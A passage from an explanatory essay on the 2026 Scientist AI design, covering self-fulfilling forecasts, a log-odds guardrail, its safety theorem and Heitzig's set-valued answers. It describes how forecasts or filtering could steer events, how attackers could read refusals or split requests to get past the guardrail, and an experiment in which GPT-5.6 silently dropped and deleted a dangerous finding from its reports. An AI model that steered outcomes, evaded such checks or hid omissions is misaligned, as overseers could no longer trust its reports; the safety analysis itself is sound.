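2. The data belong to the past, so relabelling leaves D unchanged. The top and bottom of the fraction are therefore the prior probabilities of two relabelled events.
3. Relabelling preserves prior probabilities, so the fraction equals P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D), which is P(y | x, D).

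The ideal target of training therefore doesn't favour one future over another when the prior and the data treat them alike. A real network will make errors that favour some of these futures as it trains toward that target, and a randomly initialised network almost certainly won't satisfy the definition, so Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the objective and the training process.

The definition is also only as neutral as the prior. If the prior favours one town, the swap changes the probabilities, so the definition allows training to treat the towns differently. If the past already determines an outcome, no permitted relabelling can change it.

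### Steering with accurate forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a random walk. A marker moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. Before each step, the system releases a forecast of the chance that the marker will move right. The true chance then equals the forecast, except that it can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Every forecast within those limits is therefore self-consistent.

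A predictor that favoured position +10 could exploit this. It would forecast 3/4 whenever the marker was left of +10, and 1/4 whenever it was right of it. Starting from 0, the marker would gain half a step per move on average and reach +10 in about 20 moves. Each forecast would be exactly right, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the steering.

The symmetry does rule it out. Suppose the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely. Swapping left and right, both in the forecasts and in the random noise that moves the marker, then preserves every prior probability. A consequence-invariant predictor must respect the swap, so its forecast of a move to the right from position z must equal its forecast of a move to the left from −z. Let b(z) be the forecast of a move to the right minus 1/2, which measures how hard the forecast pushes the marker to the right. Then

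b(−z) = −b(z), and so b(0) = 0.

The steering predictor breaks this rule at the starting position, 0, where b = 1/4 instead of 0. It also pushes right at both −5 and +5, where an invariant predictor would have to push in opposite directions.

An invariant predictor can still push the marker. For example, it could push towards +10 from any position right of zero and towards −10 from any position left of it. The marker would then probably end up near +10 or −10, but which one would depend on chance.

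Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, a target at the centre of the symmetry has no protection. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 when the marker is left of zero and 1/4 when it is right of zero satisfies the rule and keeps the marker near zero, even if zero is the harmful position. Second, protection depends on how many relabellings map the target to a different outcome that the predictor's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many there would be in a realistic case.

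More symmetry gives more protection. In the second version, the marker moves around a ring, and a random shift after release makes every starting position equally likely, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular position.

The bank example has no such obvious symmetry, because a run and no run aren't equally likely and swapping them would change the prior. A preference for runs might still break a subtler symmetry, but nobody has identified one. For now, the main protection against such a preference is the ban on training signals.

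### Learning effects that the data barely show

A predictor with no incentive to cause bank runs could still be wrong about what causes them. Getting accurate answers to "if you were to output q" questions is an open problem, partly because a new system's data contain none of its own released answers.

Even many records of other forecasters may not fill the gap. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study data collected while a forecaster was in use. If its forecasts followed a fixed rule based on people's circumstances, the data don't in general determine how much of an outcome came from the forecast and how much from the circumstances.

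Suppose an old forecaster always announced 0.60 for banks with heavy losses, and 60% of those banks had runs. On one theory, the announcements caused panics, and the chance of a run would otherwise have been 0.04. On another, the losses caused the runs and the announcements made no difference. Both theories fit the records equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves each at its prior probability, however many records of this kind are added. If each prior is 50%, the predictor estimates that announcing 0.60 adds 0.28 to the chance of a run. If the panic theory is right, it really adds 0.56, so a guardrail using the estimate would miss half the harm.

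Skipping some banks at random would help. Suppose the old forecaster had skipped three of these banks at random, and none of them had a run. The chance of this is 0.96³, or about 0.88, under the panic theory, but only 0.40³, or about 0.06, under the other theory. Belief in the panic theory would rise from 50% to 93%, and the estimated harm would rise to about 0.52.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify two other conditions under which the effect can be learned. One is that forecasts take only a few distinct values. Two nearly identical banks on either side of a cut-off may then get different forecasts, and a difference in their outcomes suggests that the forecast had an effect. The other is that the forecasting model is much more complex than the direct link between circumstances and outcomes.

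All three methods need a record of the forecasts. Scientist AI would be more likely than many systems to have one, because its training data attribute claims to their sources and include dates. That should preserve published forecasts, but not private ones. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, still describes separating cause from correlation as an important practical obstacle when learning from observational data.

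Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial situations in which a released prediction changes the outcome, and adding the results to the data. Developers could vary the predictions at random in these situations without endangering anyone. This could teach the predictor what do() means, but probably not how frightened depositors behave. To predict their behavior, it would have to rely on how people have reacted to other forecasters and assume that the same causal rules still apply.

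That assumption is plausible for a forecaster much like its predecessors. It is less plausible if depositors trust an AI system more than they trusted an analyst, or if millions read the same number at the same moment. Errors also grow as new forecasts differ more from old ones. In the experiment with 26 companies, each extra unit of forecast raised profits by 0.6. If a new forecast for a company were 5 higher than the old one, a model fitted to the old data would underestimate its profit by 3.

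The wording of a question doesn't solve this either. Ortega and colleagues advise using separate symbols for a value that was observed and the same value set by intervention. Three yes-or-no variables have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each value could have been either observed or set, and a model has to learn them all. They also show that recordings of an expert can be insufficient even if they include every possible sequence of events, because hidden knowledge may have shaped the expert's choices. Learning from such recordings requires assumptions about what was hidden. In Scientist AI, those assumptions come from the prior over causal models, so a bad prior could leave the predictor wrong about its own influence no matter how many such recordings it had.

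Using the system would produce some of the missing evidence, but only about the answers it releases. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to unreleased answers, including every one a guardrail blocks. Withholding some ordinary answers at random, like the counterfactual oracle's erasures, would show what happens when people get no answer, but not what a blocked answer would have done.

### Whether anyone could verify the training

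Auditors could check compliance with much of the ban by reading the training code and logs. They could confirm that no outcomes from after release enter the objective, and that developers compare saved versions only on the fixed dataset.

The formal symmetry is harder to verify. Bengio and colleagues call it difficult to test or certify from a predictor's behaviour alone, because a tester would need to find a relabelling that moves the relevant events while preserving the logic of everything else. Outside simple examples, such relabellings can be very complicated. They expect that developers can write an objective that has the property by definition, but they haven't shown that the split objective does. They argue that rewarding a predictor for bringing about favoured outcomes would break the symmetry, but leave the exact relation between the ban and the symmetry to future work.

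Even a symmetrical objective wouldn't meet the requirement, because each training update must be symmetrical too. Neural networks learn some phrasings more easily than others. A network might learn faster about "a run on the bank" than about the statement that replaces it under a relabelling. That update would break the symmetry even though nothing had rewarded a consequence. Any real network would probably fail a strict test, and a looser test would have to allow harmless asymmetries but still rule out steering. Bengio and colleagues accept that they may eventually want a weaker requirement.

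Some selection happens outside the code. Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the outcomes of releasing one predictor from influencing which later ones are selected. A company that dropped a design because customers disliked its forecasts would breach that rule. Read literally, the rule would also forbid a company from replacing a predictor because its answers had caused harm, even though most people would want the company to do so. The company could withdraw the harmful predictor and still choose a successor only by how well it explained the data, but an auditor would find it hard to confirm that the reason for the withdrawal hadn't affected the choice.

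## The 2026 rule for withholding an answer that raises the odds of harm

Developers are not allowed to train the 2026 predictor on the effects of its answers, so they need another way to stop harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues use a rule in the scaffold that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

### The score and the threshold

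People choose the harmful event H and describe it in ordinary language. If q is the candidate answer and c is the context, which can include earlier queries, then

score(q) = max{0, logit Q(H | c, do(answer = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(answer = none))}.

Here Q is the predictor's estimate and logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The guardrail withholds q if the score is at least α, a threshold people set in advance. With α = 1, an answer may multiply the odds of harm by any factor less than e (about 2.7). The table applies this threshold to the earlier examples.

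| Answer | Chance of harm if withheld | Chance if released | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank, forecast of 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.49 | Release |
| Original bank, forecast of 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.58 | 36 | Withhold |
| Weaker bank, forecast of 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 11 | Withhold |
| Weapon recipe, answer of 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.10 | 3 | Withhold |

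The rule counts a negative change as zero, so a forecast that halves the risk of a bank run scores zero, the same as a forecast of the tides. The definition allows a threshold as strict as α = 0. Since no score is below zero, a guardrail with that threshold would withhold every answer.

Because the rule compares odds, the rise in probability it allows varies widely. With α = 1, it allows an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.0027, from 0.04 to 0.10, or from 0.50 to 0.73, but it blocks one that raises the chance from one in a billion to three in a billion. Blocking such a small rise is sensible if H is a catastrophe but strange if H is a minor nuisance.

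The design can also miss increases in the risk of very rare harms. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so it replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, and limits probabilities near 1 in the same way. If the floor is one in ten thousand, an answer that raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score zero instead of 4.6. The floor therefore has to be well below the rarest risk that matters. The predictor also outputs its probabilities with a fixed number of binary digits, and needs about 20 of them to express one in a million.

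The log scale helps when the description of H is ambiguous. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.001 on either of two readings if the guardrail withholds an answer. Releasing the answer changes nothing on the likelier reading but raises the chance to 0.05 on the other, which has a weight of 10%. The average chance after release is 0.0059, which gives a score of 1.78, so the guardrail withholds the answer. A limit of 0.10 on the rise in probability would have allowed it. The 2025 plan was similarly cautious because it counted a violation of any plausible reading.

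Bengio and colleagues don't try to specify H. They write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They argue that an imperfect H is more tolerable here because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. H does affect training in one respect, though, because the training questions must include enough questions about H, of the kind the guardrail will use, that a predictor can't reach a low loss without accounting for them.

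### Two definitions of the answer

The paper defines q as a self-consistent answer, or the nearest available approximation, when it introduces the score. In the definition of the guarded system, q is instead Q(y | x), the predictor's estimate of the event y given the background x, with no do() clause. Both definitions give 0.9 for the recipe, because an answer can't change whether the recipe works.

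For the bank, they differ. The plain estimate is an average over everything the system might do, weighted by how likely the predictor considers each possibility. Suppose it expects silence with probability 50%, a calming forecast with probability 30% and an alarming one with probability 20%. For the original bank, its plain estimate of a run is

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.146.

Publishing 0.146 would cause a panic, so the guardrail withholds it. Depositors get no forecast, although the self-consistent answer of 0.02 would have passed the check and been correct. If the predictor instead gave the alarming forecast a 5% chance and the calming one 45%, the plain estimate would be 0.059, which would pass but be about three times the true chance once people had read it.

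Mixing the definitions would be worse. An engineer could compute the score for the self-consistent estimate of 0.02, find no harm, and then release the plain estimate of 0.146. The guardrail has to check the number that people will see.

The paper's safety theorem covers the version that releases plain estimates, even though the paper elsewhere recommends self-consistent ones. The proof would also work for self-consistent estimates. But the theorem is useful only if dangerous predictors are rare, and switching versions changes which predictors are dangerous, so their rarity would need a new argument.

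### Keeping the criterion outside the predictor

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can block answers based on their effects without breaking the ban on considering effects. The guarded system is deliberately sensitive to consequences, but the predictor inside it is not. The predictor supplies two probabilities. The scaffold subtracts one from the other, compares the difference with α, and releases or withholds the answer. The predictor's training never uses that decision.

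Developers can easily break this separation by accident. For example, if they have two saved versions of a predictor and keep the one whose answers the guardrail blocks less often, they have selected a predictor for the predicted effects of its answers, which the ban on training signals forbids.

Bengio and colleagues also require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, including whether to release an answer and which self-consistent answer to use. Acceptable criteria include accuracy on fixed data, how closely a forecast satisfies the self-consistency equation, and the predictor's estimates of harm.

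An experiment with ordinary AI models shows what can happen without a written criterion. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) cast models as research agents reporting several verified findings, including one that people could misuse. The prompt didn't label any finding as dangerous, but it included the fact that the reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of episodes it also deleted the finding. The other three models rarely deleted it and always disclosed the deletion when they did.

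Anyone reading those reports could not tell that a finding was missing or what standard GPT-5.6 had applied, though some people would approve of its choice. Under the 2026 rule, the user sees a refusal, and an auditor can look up the score and threshold that produced it.

The auditor would still have to trust the two probabilities. The design helps a little, because a component called the explainer generates intermediate statements in plain language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. An auditor could read the statements behind a low estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in such statements.

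The paper doesn't specify who should do the auditing. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, the unsigned forum post, argues that, in the 2025 plan, keeping a predictor free of a dangerous scaffold is a governance commitment, which no theorem about training can guarantee. The same is true of the 2026 audit requirement, since a company could raise α from 1 to 5 without retraining anything. Lu and Bengio want independent verification and operational controls around the predictor, which would at least let someone else check the threshold.

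### Steering by filtering

Withholding some forecasts and releasing others can steer events even if the predictor has no preferences. In the random walk, for example, a marker moves right with whatever probability the system announces, between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose the marker is equally likely to move left or right when there is no forecast, and the predictor proposes 1/4 and 3/4 equally often. If the scaffold released every forecast, the marker would not drift on average.

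Let H be the event that the marker reaches −10, and let α be low enough that the guardrail withholds every forecast of 1/4. The guardrail still releases the forecasts of 3/4, and each moves the marker half a step to the right on average. Averaged over all moves, the marker therefore drifts right by a quarter of a step per move and is near +10 after about 40 moves. This happens even though every released forecast is accurate and the rule concerns only −10.

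Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold can make the whole system agentic. They claim only that any agency the system has should come from criteria that people wrote down and can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and by that standard a filter has little, because it can withhold an answer of 1/4 but can't replace it with 3/4.

This answers the worry about hidden goals well, but it is less convincing about side effects, since an auditor who read the rule would find no mention of +10. To notice the drift, the auditor would have to study the combined effect of the released forecasts. The scaffold would also steer much more strongly if it could keep generating candidates until one passed, because it would then be searching for answers with particular effects.

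### Choosing between forecasts that both come true

For the original bank, 0.02 and 0.60 are both self-consistent. If the scaffold picks 0.02 because that answer leads to fewer runs, it has chosen an outcome. This seems more troubling in a case Heitzig gives, where a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed and investors will read the reply. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would come true if announced, so the system decides her company's prospects when it picks a number, and it does so for reasons she didn't give in her question.

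Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow the scaffold to prefer the self-consistent answer with the lower estimated chance of H. They consider this acceptable because the preference belongs to the scaffold and people can audit it. In the bank example, few would object, since someone has to decide and a run is bad for nearly everyone.

The order of the criteria matters, however. Suppose the predictor estimates a chance of 0.60 after a forecast of 0.60, but 0.021 after a forecast of 0.02. A scaffold that looked for the closest fit first would pick 0.60, which the guardrail would then withhold, leaving depositors with no forecast. A scaffold that compared the harms first would release 0.02.

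For the startup, the criteria may not determine which answer to give. If H is an attack with a weapon, 0.1 and 0.9 both score zero and both satisfy the self-consistency equation. Accuracy on fixed data can't help choose between them because it only ranks different predictors, and both answers come from the same one. Someone would have to add a rule such as "announce the lowest", which would cause the startup to fail. An audit would reveal that rule, but the rule still wouldn't be neutral.

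### What a refusal gives away

Heitzig assumes that a refusal gives people no information and uses their reaction to it as a baseline. This works only if people can't infer anything from the refusal, and a guardrail that judges each answer separately makes such inferences easy.

Suppose attackers submit many weapon recipes, most of which don't work. The system tells them when a recipe doesn't work, because that answer doesn't raise the risk of an attack, and refuses to answer when a recipe works. Attackers who notice the pattern learn from a refusal that their recipe works, so the chance of an attack after a refusal is 0.003, the same as after an answer of 0.9. Because releasing the answer now adds no risk compared with refusing, it scores zero and the rule allows it.

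But if the system routinely released such answers, people would no longer learn anything from a refusal. The chance of an attack after a refusal would return to 0.001 and the score to 1.10, so the rule would require withholding again. People's reaction to either policy makes the rule require the other, just as the fuel company's reaction to each petrol forecast made it wrong.

The do() clause stops the predictor from treating its own refusal as evidence about the recipe, but the problem remains because attackers can still draw that inference. The predictor would fall into circular reasoning if it modelled their reasoning well, and would use the wrong baseline if it ignored their reasoning.

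The scaffold's designers could avoid this problem with a separate rule to refuse every question about weapon recipes, including recipes that don't work, so that a refusal depends only on the question. They would then lose the benefit of telling attackers that a recipe won't work.

Withholding an answer can also do harm directly. When the guardrail blocks the forecast of 0.60, it protects the bank from a run, but someone who opens an account that week might have wanted the warning. The score omits that person's loss unless H includes it. For agents, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action instead of silence.

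*From Refusal to Recovery* argues that an AI agent's refusal to act isn't always safe, and proposes guardrails that replace a risky output with a safe one. This suits an agent that is about to crash a car but not a predictor, because replacing a forecast of 0.60 with a more reassuring number would mean choosing the forecast for its effects.

A guardrail cannot always block every harmful output without also blocking harmless ones, so it may not avoid these drawbacks. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy, any computable guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

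The theorem doesn't directly constrain the 2026 predictor, which answers questions of limited length with numbers of limited precision. It would matter if the same guardrail screened free text from another model. Even then, a computer could enforce "withhold if the estimated score is at least 1" exactly, but it might be unable to enforce the policy people care about, which is to withhold whatever would actually do harm.

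### Many small permitted harms

Fifty answers that each score 0.1 would all pass with α = 1. If their effects add up, the log-odds of harm rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. A 0.001 chance of an attack would become about 0.13.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on how far the whole series of releases may raise the log-odds of harm compared with never answering anything. They say the rule for single answers doesn't ensure that the system stays within this limit. When the number of releases is fixed, they suggest dividing A_safe among the releases. If A_safe is 1 and there will be 50 releases, each could raise the log-odds by up to 0.02.

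This becomes impractical for a popular service. A million releases would get 0.000001 each, which is a change in probability of about one in a billion when the base risk is 0.001. Probably no predictor could estimate people's behaviour that precisely. Bengio and colleagues mention periodic resets and running budgets as alternatives, but leave them to future work.

Budgets also depend on scores adding up, which they often don't. They would add up if the guardrail scored each answer given everything already released, on the assumption that nothing more would follow. The log-odds after one release would then be the starting point for the next, so the intermediate values would cancel. Counting reductions in risk as zero would bias the total toward overstating the risk.

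The paper's definition instead changes one answer and leaves the system's behaviour on all other questions as it was, which can hide harm when answers overlap. Suppose 50 members of a group ask differently worded versions of the recipe question and share the replies. If the system is going to answer the other 49, withholding any one reply makes no difference, so each answer scores zero. All 50 pass, although together they triple the risk of an attack. The example of the drone strike on the doomed refugees raised the same problem.

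Answers can also be harmful in combination. Half of a recipe may be useless alone, so releasing it scores zero. The second half completes the recipe and should score 1.10, but the guardrail can assign that score only if its input shows that the user already has the first half. Including past queries in the context c would help, but the paper makes this optional, and a user could send each half of the request from a different account.

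### The safety theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if the guarded system built on it raises the log-odds of H, computed under the ideal posterior, by more than A_safe over the whole series of releases.

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors by their loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior's. A loss band is a group of predictors with nearly the same loss. The theorem then uses two quantities:

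- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band.

At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

By the definitions of C_bad and R_shell, the share of dangerous predictors within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average of those shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it can't exceed the same limit. For example, if at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance is at most one in a million.

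Everything therefore depends on whether the two quantities are small. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually causes severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. If this takes 100 harmful replies per user, a predictor acting as the guardrail has to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

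Bengio and colleagues present that number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. The errors might not be, because one learned mistake could produce all 10,000 of them. If one predictor in a hundred had wrongly learned to treat flattery as harmless, and the chatbot did its damage through flattery, about 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Errors shared by copies of a model would have a similar effect. The researchers concede that dangerous predictors could be common if a network can make the relevant errors without much change in its loss.

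Barely trained networks can also weaken the bound, because R_shell is the maximum over all loss bands, including those with very high loss. A random network might put the chance of harm near 0.5 whether or not the chatbot sends its reply. The two estimates would nearly cancel, the score would be close to zero, and the guardrail would approve all 10,000 replies without any coordinated deception. A model that assumes its answers have no effects fails in the same way. If most random networks behave like this, R_shell is close to 1 and the bound gives no protection.

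The paper suggests that starting with estimates near 0.5 makes missed dangers less likely, because missing a danger would require a low estimate of harm. That would be right for a guardrail that limited the estimate itself, but this one limits the difference between two estimates. An appendix offers a partial remedy by bounding each band separately and weighting it by how often training ends up there, so the barely trained networks stop mattering once training has moved well past them. The result could then protect a finished predictor, but not one put into use very early in training.

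C_bad is supposed to be small because no training signal favours harm. Training favours other features, such as a good fit to the data, and these might happen to be more common among dangerous predictors. The theorem requires any such accidental effect to have a limit.

Bengio and colleagues separately assume that a guarded system using the ideal posterior would stay within A_safe, which the theorem can't establish. If the ideal posterior let through too many small harms, predictors very close to it would probably do the same, and training would be heading towards a dangerous target. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this condition for each harm and each way of using the system.

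With that assumption, there is also a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad or R_shell. Given enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system approaches one that is assumed to be safe. This result covers only the limit of training, while the main theorem is meant to cover every training step.

Neither result protects against a mistaken posterior. If the data produce a posterior that underestimates how readily depositors panic, the test for danger uses the same low estimate. LawZero says accuracy and safety reinforce each other, with no trade-off. That is plausible for training, but users give up accurate information for safety when the guardrail withholds a correct answer about a weapon recipe.

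The safety case is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. Evidence from other systems is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving forecasts a larger role in a guardrail didn't steadily improve safety.

To test the claim that R_shell is small, Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from random starting points, then searching for dangerous predictors among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would prove much less, since dangerous predictors could be too rare for the search to find but still common enough to matter.

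## Set-valued answers, which remove the choice among self-fulfilling values

When either of two forecasts would come true if reported, the 2026 Scientist AI design has the scaffold choose between them by written, audited criteria. Heitzig proposes removing the choice, because a capable system allowed to pick among self-fulfilling answers could learn to pick the ones that suit it. The oracle would instead report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance. Heitzig doesn't try to stop answers from influencing people, since people consult a forecaster to help them decide how to act.

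### The wrong-world objection

Inert-answer queries also remove the choice among self-fulfilling values, because only one probability is correct if nobody hears the forecast. Heitzig objects that readers know this premise is false, since they already intended to read the answer when they asked. If the outcome depends on what they believe after reading, the answer describes a world where nobody read it instead of the actual one, as the original bank's 0.04 does once depositors have read it.

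Making the imagined world safer can also make it less like ours. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a predictor about a world in which nobody sees its predictions. It adds that this world should probably contain no powerful AI systems, because a prediction could have indirect effects through them. If half the depositors at a real bank took advice from AI systems, a forecast for a world without such systems could be wrong about that bank even if the forecast were never published.

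The objection doesn't apply to questions like whether a weapon recipe works, because believing the answer doesn't change whether it is true. Somebody may also want an inert answer. A regulator might ask how likely a run would be if nobody published a forecast, and 0.04 remains the right answer to that question after the regulator has read it, even though it is wrong as a forecast of what will happen next.

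Heitzig attributes inert-answer queries to two sources, but neither proposes them. The paper on harm bounds by Bengio and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024, estimates the harm of actions that another system proposes. It doesn't suggest asking questions as if answers had no effects. In LawZero's overview, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", which takes the effects of that hypothetical answer into account. The confusion is understandable, because the overview credits this idea to earlier work on oracles, and the counterfactual oracle does answer for a world without readers. The 2025 plan of Bengio and colleagues would have been a better source to cite, because it does include queries that assume somebody deletes the answer immediately. Heitzig's objection doesn't depend on who proposed the queries.

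### What the set has to satisfy

In Heitzig's startup example, a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true if announced. The 0.8 is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast would move the outcome towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one would move it towards 0.9. Armstrong and O'Rorke would rather not put such a question to an oracle that people listen to. In another version of their paper, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), they say that among the worst questions to ask are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it. Heitzig would still answer the question, but with a set of values instead of a single one.

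Let f(C) be the chance of the event if the oracle reports the set C, and f(∅) the chance if it refuses to answer. Requiring only that f(C) be one of the values in C is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes and gives the reader no information. In the startup example, {0.1} and {0.9} both pass but share no value, so no passing set is contained in all the others, and somebody would still have to choose. The requirement also doesn't cover what happens if readers believe only part of the answer.

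Heitzig's definition does. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

To check a set C, one considers every way readers could narrow it, from keeping all of it to disregarding it completely, which counts as a refusal. For each, one computes the chance of the event if readers acted on that narrower answer. The results must be exactly the values in C. Then no narrowing can make the answer wrong, and every value in C would result from some narrowing.

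A smallest such set always exists. Let F(C) be the set of results for C. A larger set can be narrowed in more ways, so if A lies inside B, then F(A) lies inside F(B). A set C is sealed if F(C) lies inside C, meaning that no narrowing of C leads to a value outside it.

1. The set of all probabilities is sealed, so there is at least one sealed set. Let M be the overlap of all of them.
2. M lies inside every sealed set C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. F(M) is therefore inside every sealed set, and so inside M.
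3. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is itself sealed and must contain M. Therefore F(M) = M.

Every strongly self-consistent set is sealed, so M is the smallest one. M always contains f(∅), so it is never empty. This is the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Alfred Tarski published in 1955. Unlike the existence result for single forecasts, it doesn't require the true chance to change continuously with the forecast.

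### Building the set from a refusal

One can often find the smallest set by starting from a refusal and adding values until nothing new appears. The invented bank from earlier, which is not Heitzig's example, illustrates the steps. Suppose that depositors react to the largest value in a set, as readers do in one of Heitzig's examples. They calm down if that value is at most 0.10 and panic if it is higher.

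1. Start with no values. The oracle can only refuse, which leaves the chance of a run at 0.04, so the set becomes {0.04}.
2. Depositors can disregard {0.04}, which gives 0.04, or accept it, which gives 0.02. The set becomes {0.02, 0.04}.
3. Whichever of these values depositors accept, the largest is below 0.10 and the result is 0.02. Disregarding both gives 0.04. Nothing new appears, so the search stops.

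The oracle reports that the chance is 2% or 4%, and the true chance after release is 2%. The set includes 4% only to cover the case where depositors ignore the report. The other self-fulfilling forecast, 60%, never appears because no step that starts from a refusal leads to a value above 10%.

The method also handles the attentive fuel company, for which every single-valued forecast was wrong. A refusal leaves the chance of a shortage at 20%. If an answer includes any value of 10% or more, the company sends extra tankers, which cut the chance to 2%. The steps produce {20%}, then {2%, 20%}, and stop there. When that set is released, the company sends the tankers, and the resulting chance of 2% is in the set. If an answer has no effect on the event, as with the weapon recipe, the set contains only the ordinary estimate of 0.9.

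Sometimes the steps never end. Suppose a refusal leads to a chance of 0.2, and an answer whose largest value is p leads to a chance of 0.3 + p/2. Starting from 0.2, the steps add 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, approaching 0.6 without reaching it. Readers who believed the whole set would bring about a chance of 0.6, which is not in the set, so Heitzig adds such limits to the answer.

An interval from 0.2 to 0.6 would be easier to report. Heitzig proves that the smallest interval runs from the true chance after a refusal to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. The proof assumes that the true chance rises or stays level, without jumps, as a single-number forecast rises, and that readers never react more extremely to a range than to some value within it. Under those assumptions, the scaffold only has to follow a sequence of single numbers. If it rounds the endpoints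 outwards to two decimal places, each new step must widen the interval by at least 0.01, so the search ends within about a hundred steps.

The endpoint isn't always the nearest self-fulfilling value. If a refusal gave the startup a 0.6 chance of success, successive forecasts would fall until they settled at 0.1, even though 0.9 is closer, because 0.6 is below the tipping point of 0.8.

### When the answer includes the panic

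The smallest set can miss self-fulfilling values far from the refusal baseline, so Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant. It starts from the baseline and every single-valued forecast that would come true, then adds values in the same way. For the bank, the starting set is {0.02, 0.04, 0.60}, and the steps add nothing to it.

Releasing that set causes the panic, because depositors react to the 0.60 and the chance of a run rises from 0.04 to 0.60. The answer is correct by Heitzig's definition, since 0.60 is in the set, and the oracle did not choose what to report. Heitzig doesn't use this example or claim that the rule prevents harm, but the example shows that a rule can determine the answer without determining whether to release it. Under the log-odds rule, this answer would score 3.58 and the oracle would withhold it.

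The smallest set can do the same damage. For the weaker bank, a refusal leaves the chance of a run at 0.12. Suppose that a forecast of 0.10 or less would halve that chance to 0.06, and that any higher forecast would cause a panic and raise it to 0.60. The first step gives {0.12}. Since 0.12 is above 0.10, the second step gives {0.12, 0.60}, and the search stops there. Releasing this set makes a run five times as likely as it would be after a refusal. A forecast of 0.06 would also have come true, but the search never finds it.

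A set-valued answer gives the guardrail some help when the question is about the harm itself. Because the set contains the result of every narrowing, its highest value is the highest chance of harm that any reading of the answer could produce. For {0.02, 0.04}, that value is 0.04, which is no higher than the chance of harm after a refusal. The set doesn't help in the weapon recipe case, because it describes whether the recipe works, while the harm is an attack.

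The guardrail also has to predict how people react to sets. If depositors looked at the smallest value instead of the largest, the even-handed answer for the original bank would calm them. Records of past forecasts may be of little help in predicting these reactions, since many forecasters publish a single number. The guardrail also has far more answers to consider, because two decimal places allow 101 possible forecasts but 5,151 possible intervals.

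### A replacement for audited selection

Heitzig presents the method as an addition to Scientist AI. The predictor would estimate what would happen if each candidate set were released, and the scaffold would search for the set to release. This search would replace the step at which Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among self-consistent forecasts. Developers could still score the predictor on single probabilities, as long as no training signal passes back through the search. The rule's only setting is which kinds of set to allow, such as intervals. It also treats high and low probabilities alike, so asking about "no run" instead of "a run" changes each probability p in the answer to 1 − p.

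Heitzig acknowledges that the 2026 design releases one output, but the method produces a set. Reporting even an interval would require a second number and new statements to describe it.

Sets could also improve the guardrail's own estimates. Heitzig suggests comparing the highest plausible estimate of harm with the threshold, and allowing the guardrail to defer the decision as well as release or withhold the answer. Suppose the threshold for added risk is 0.10 and the estimates run from 0.01 to 0.30. The guardrail wouldn't release the answer, but it could refer it to a person and refuse outright only when even the lowest estimate is above the threshold.

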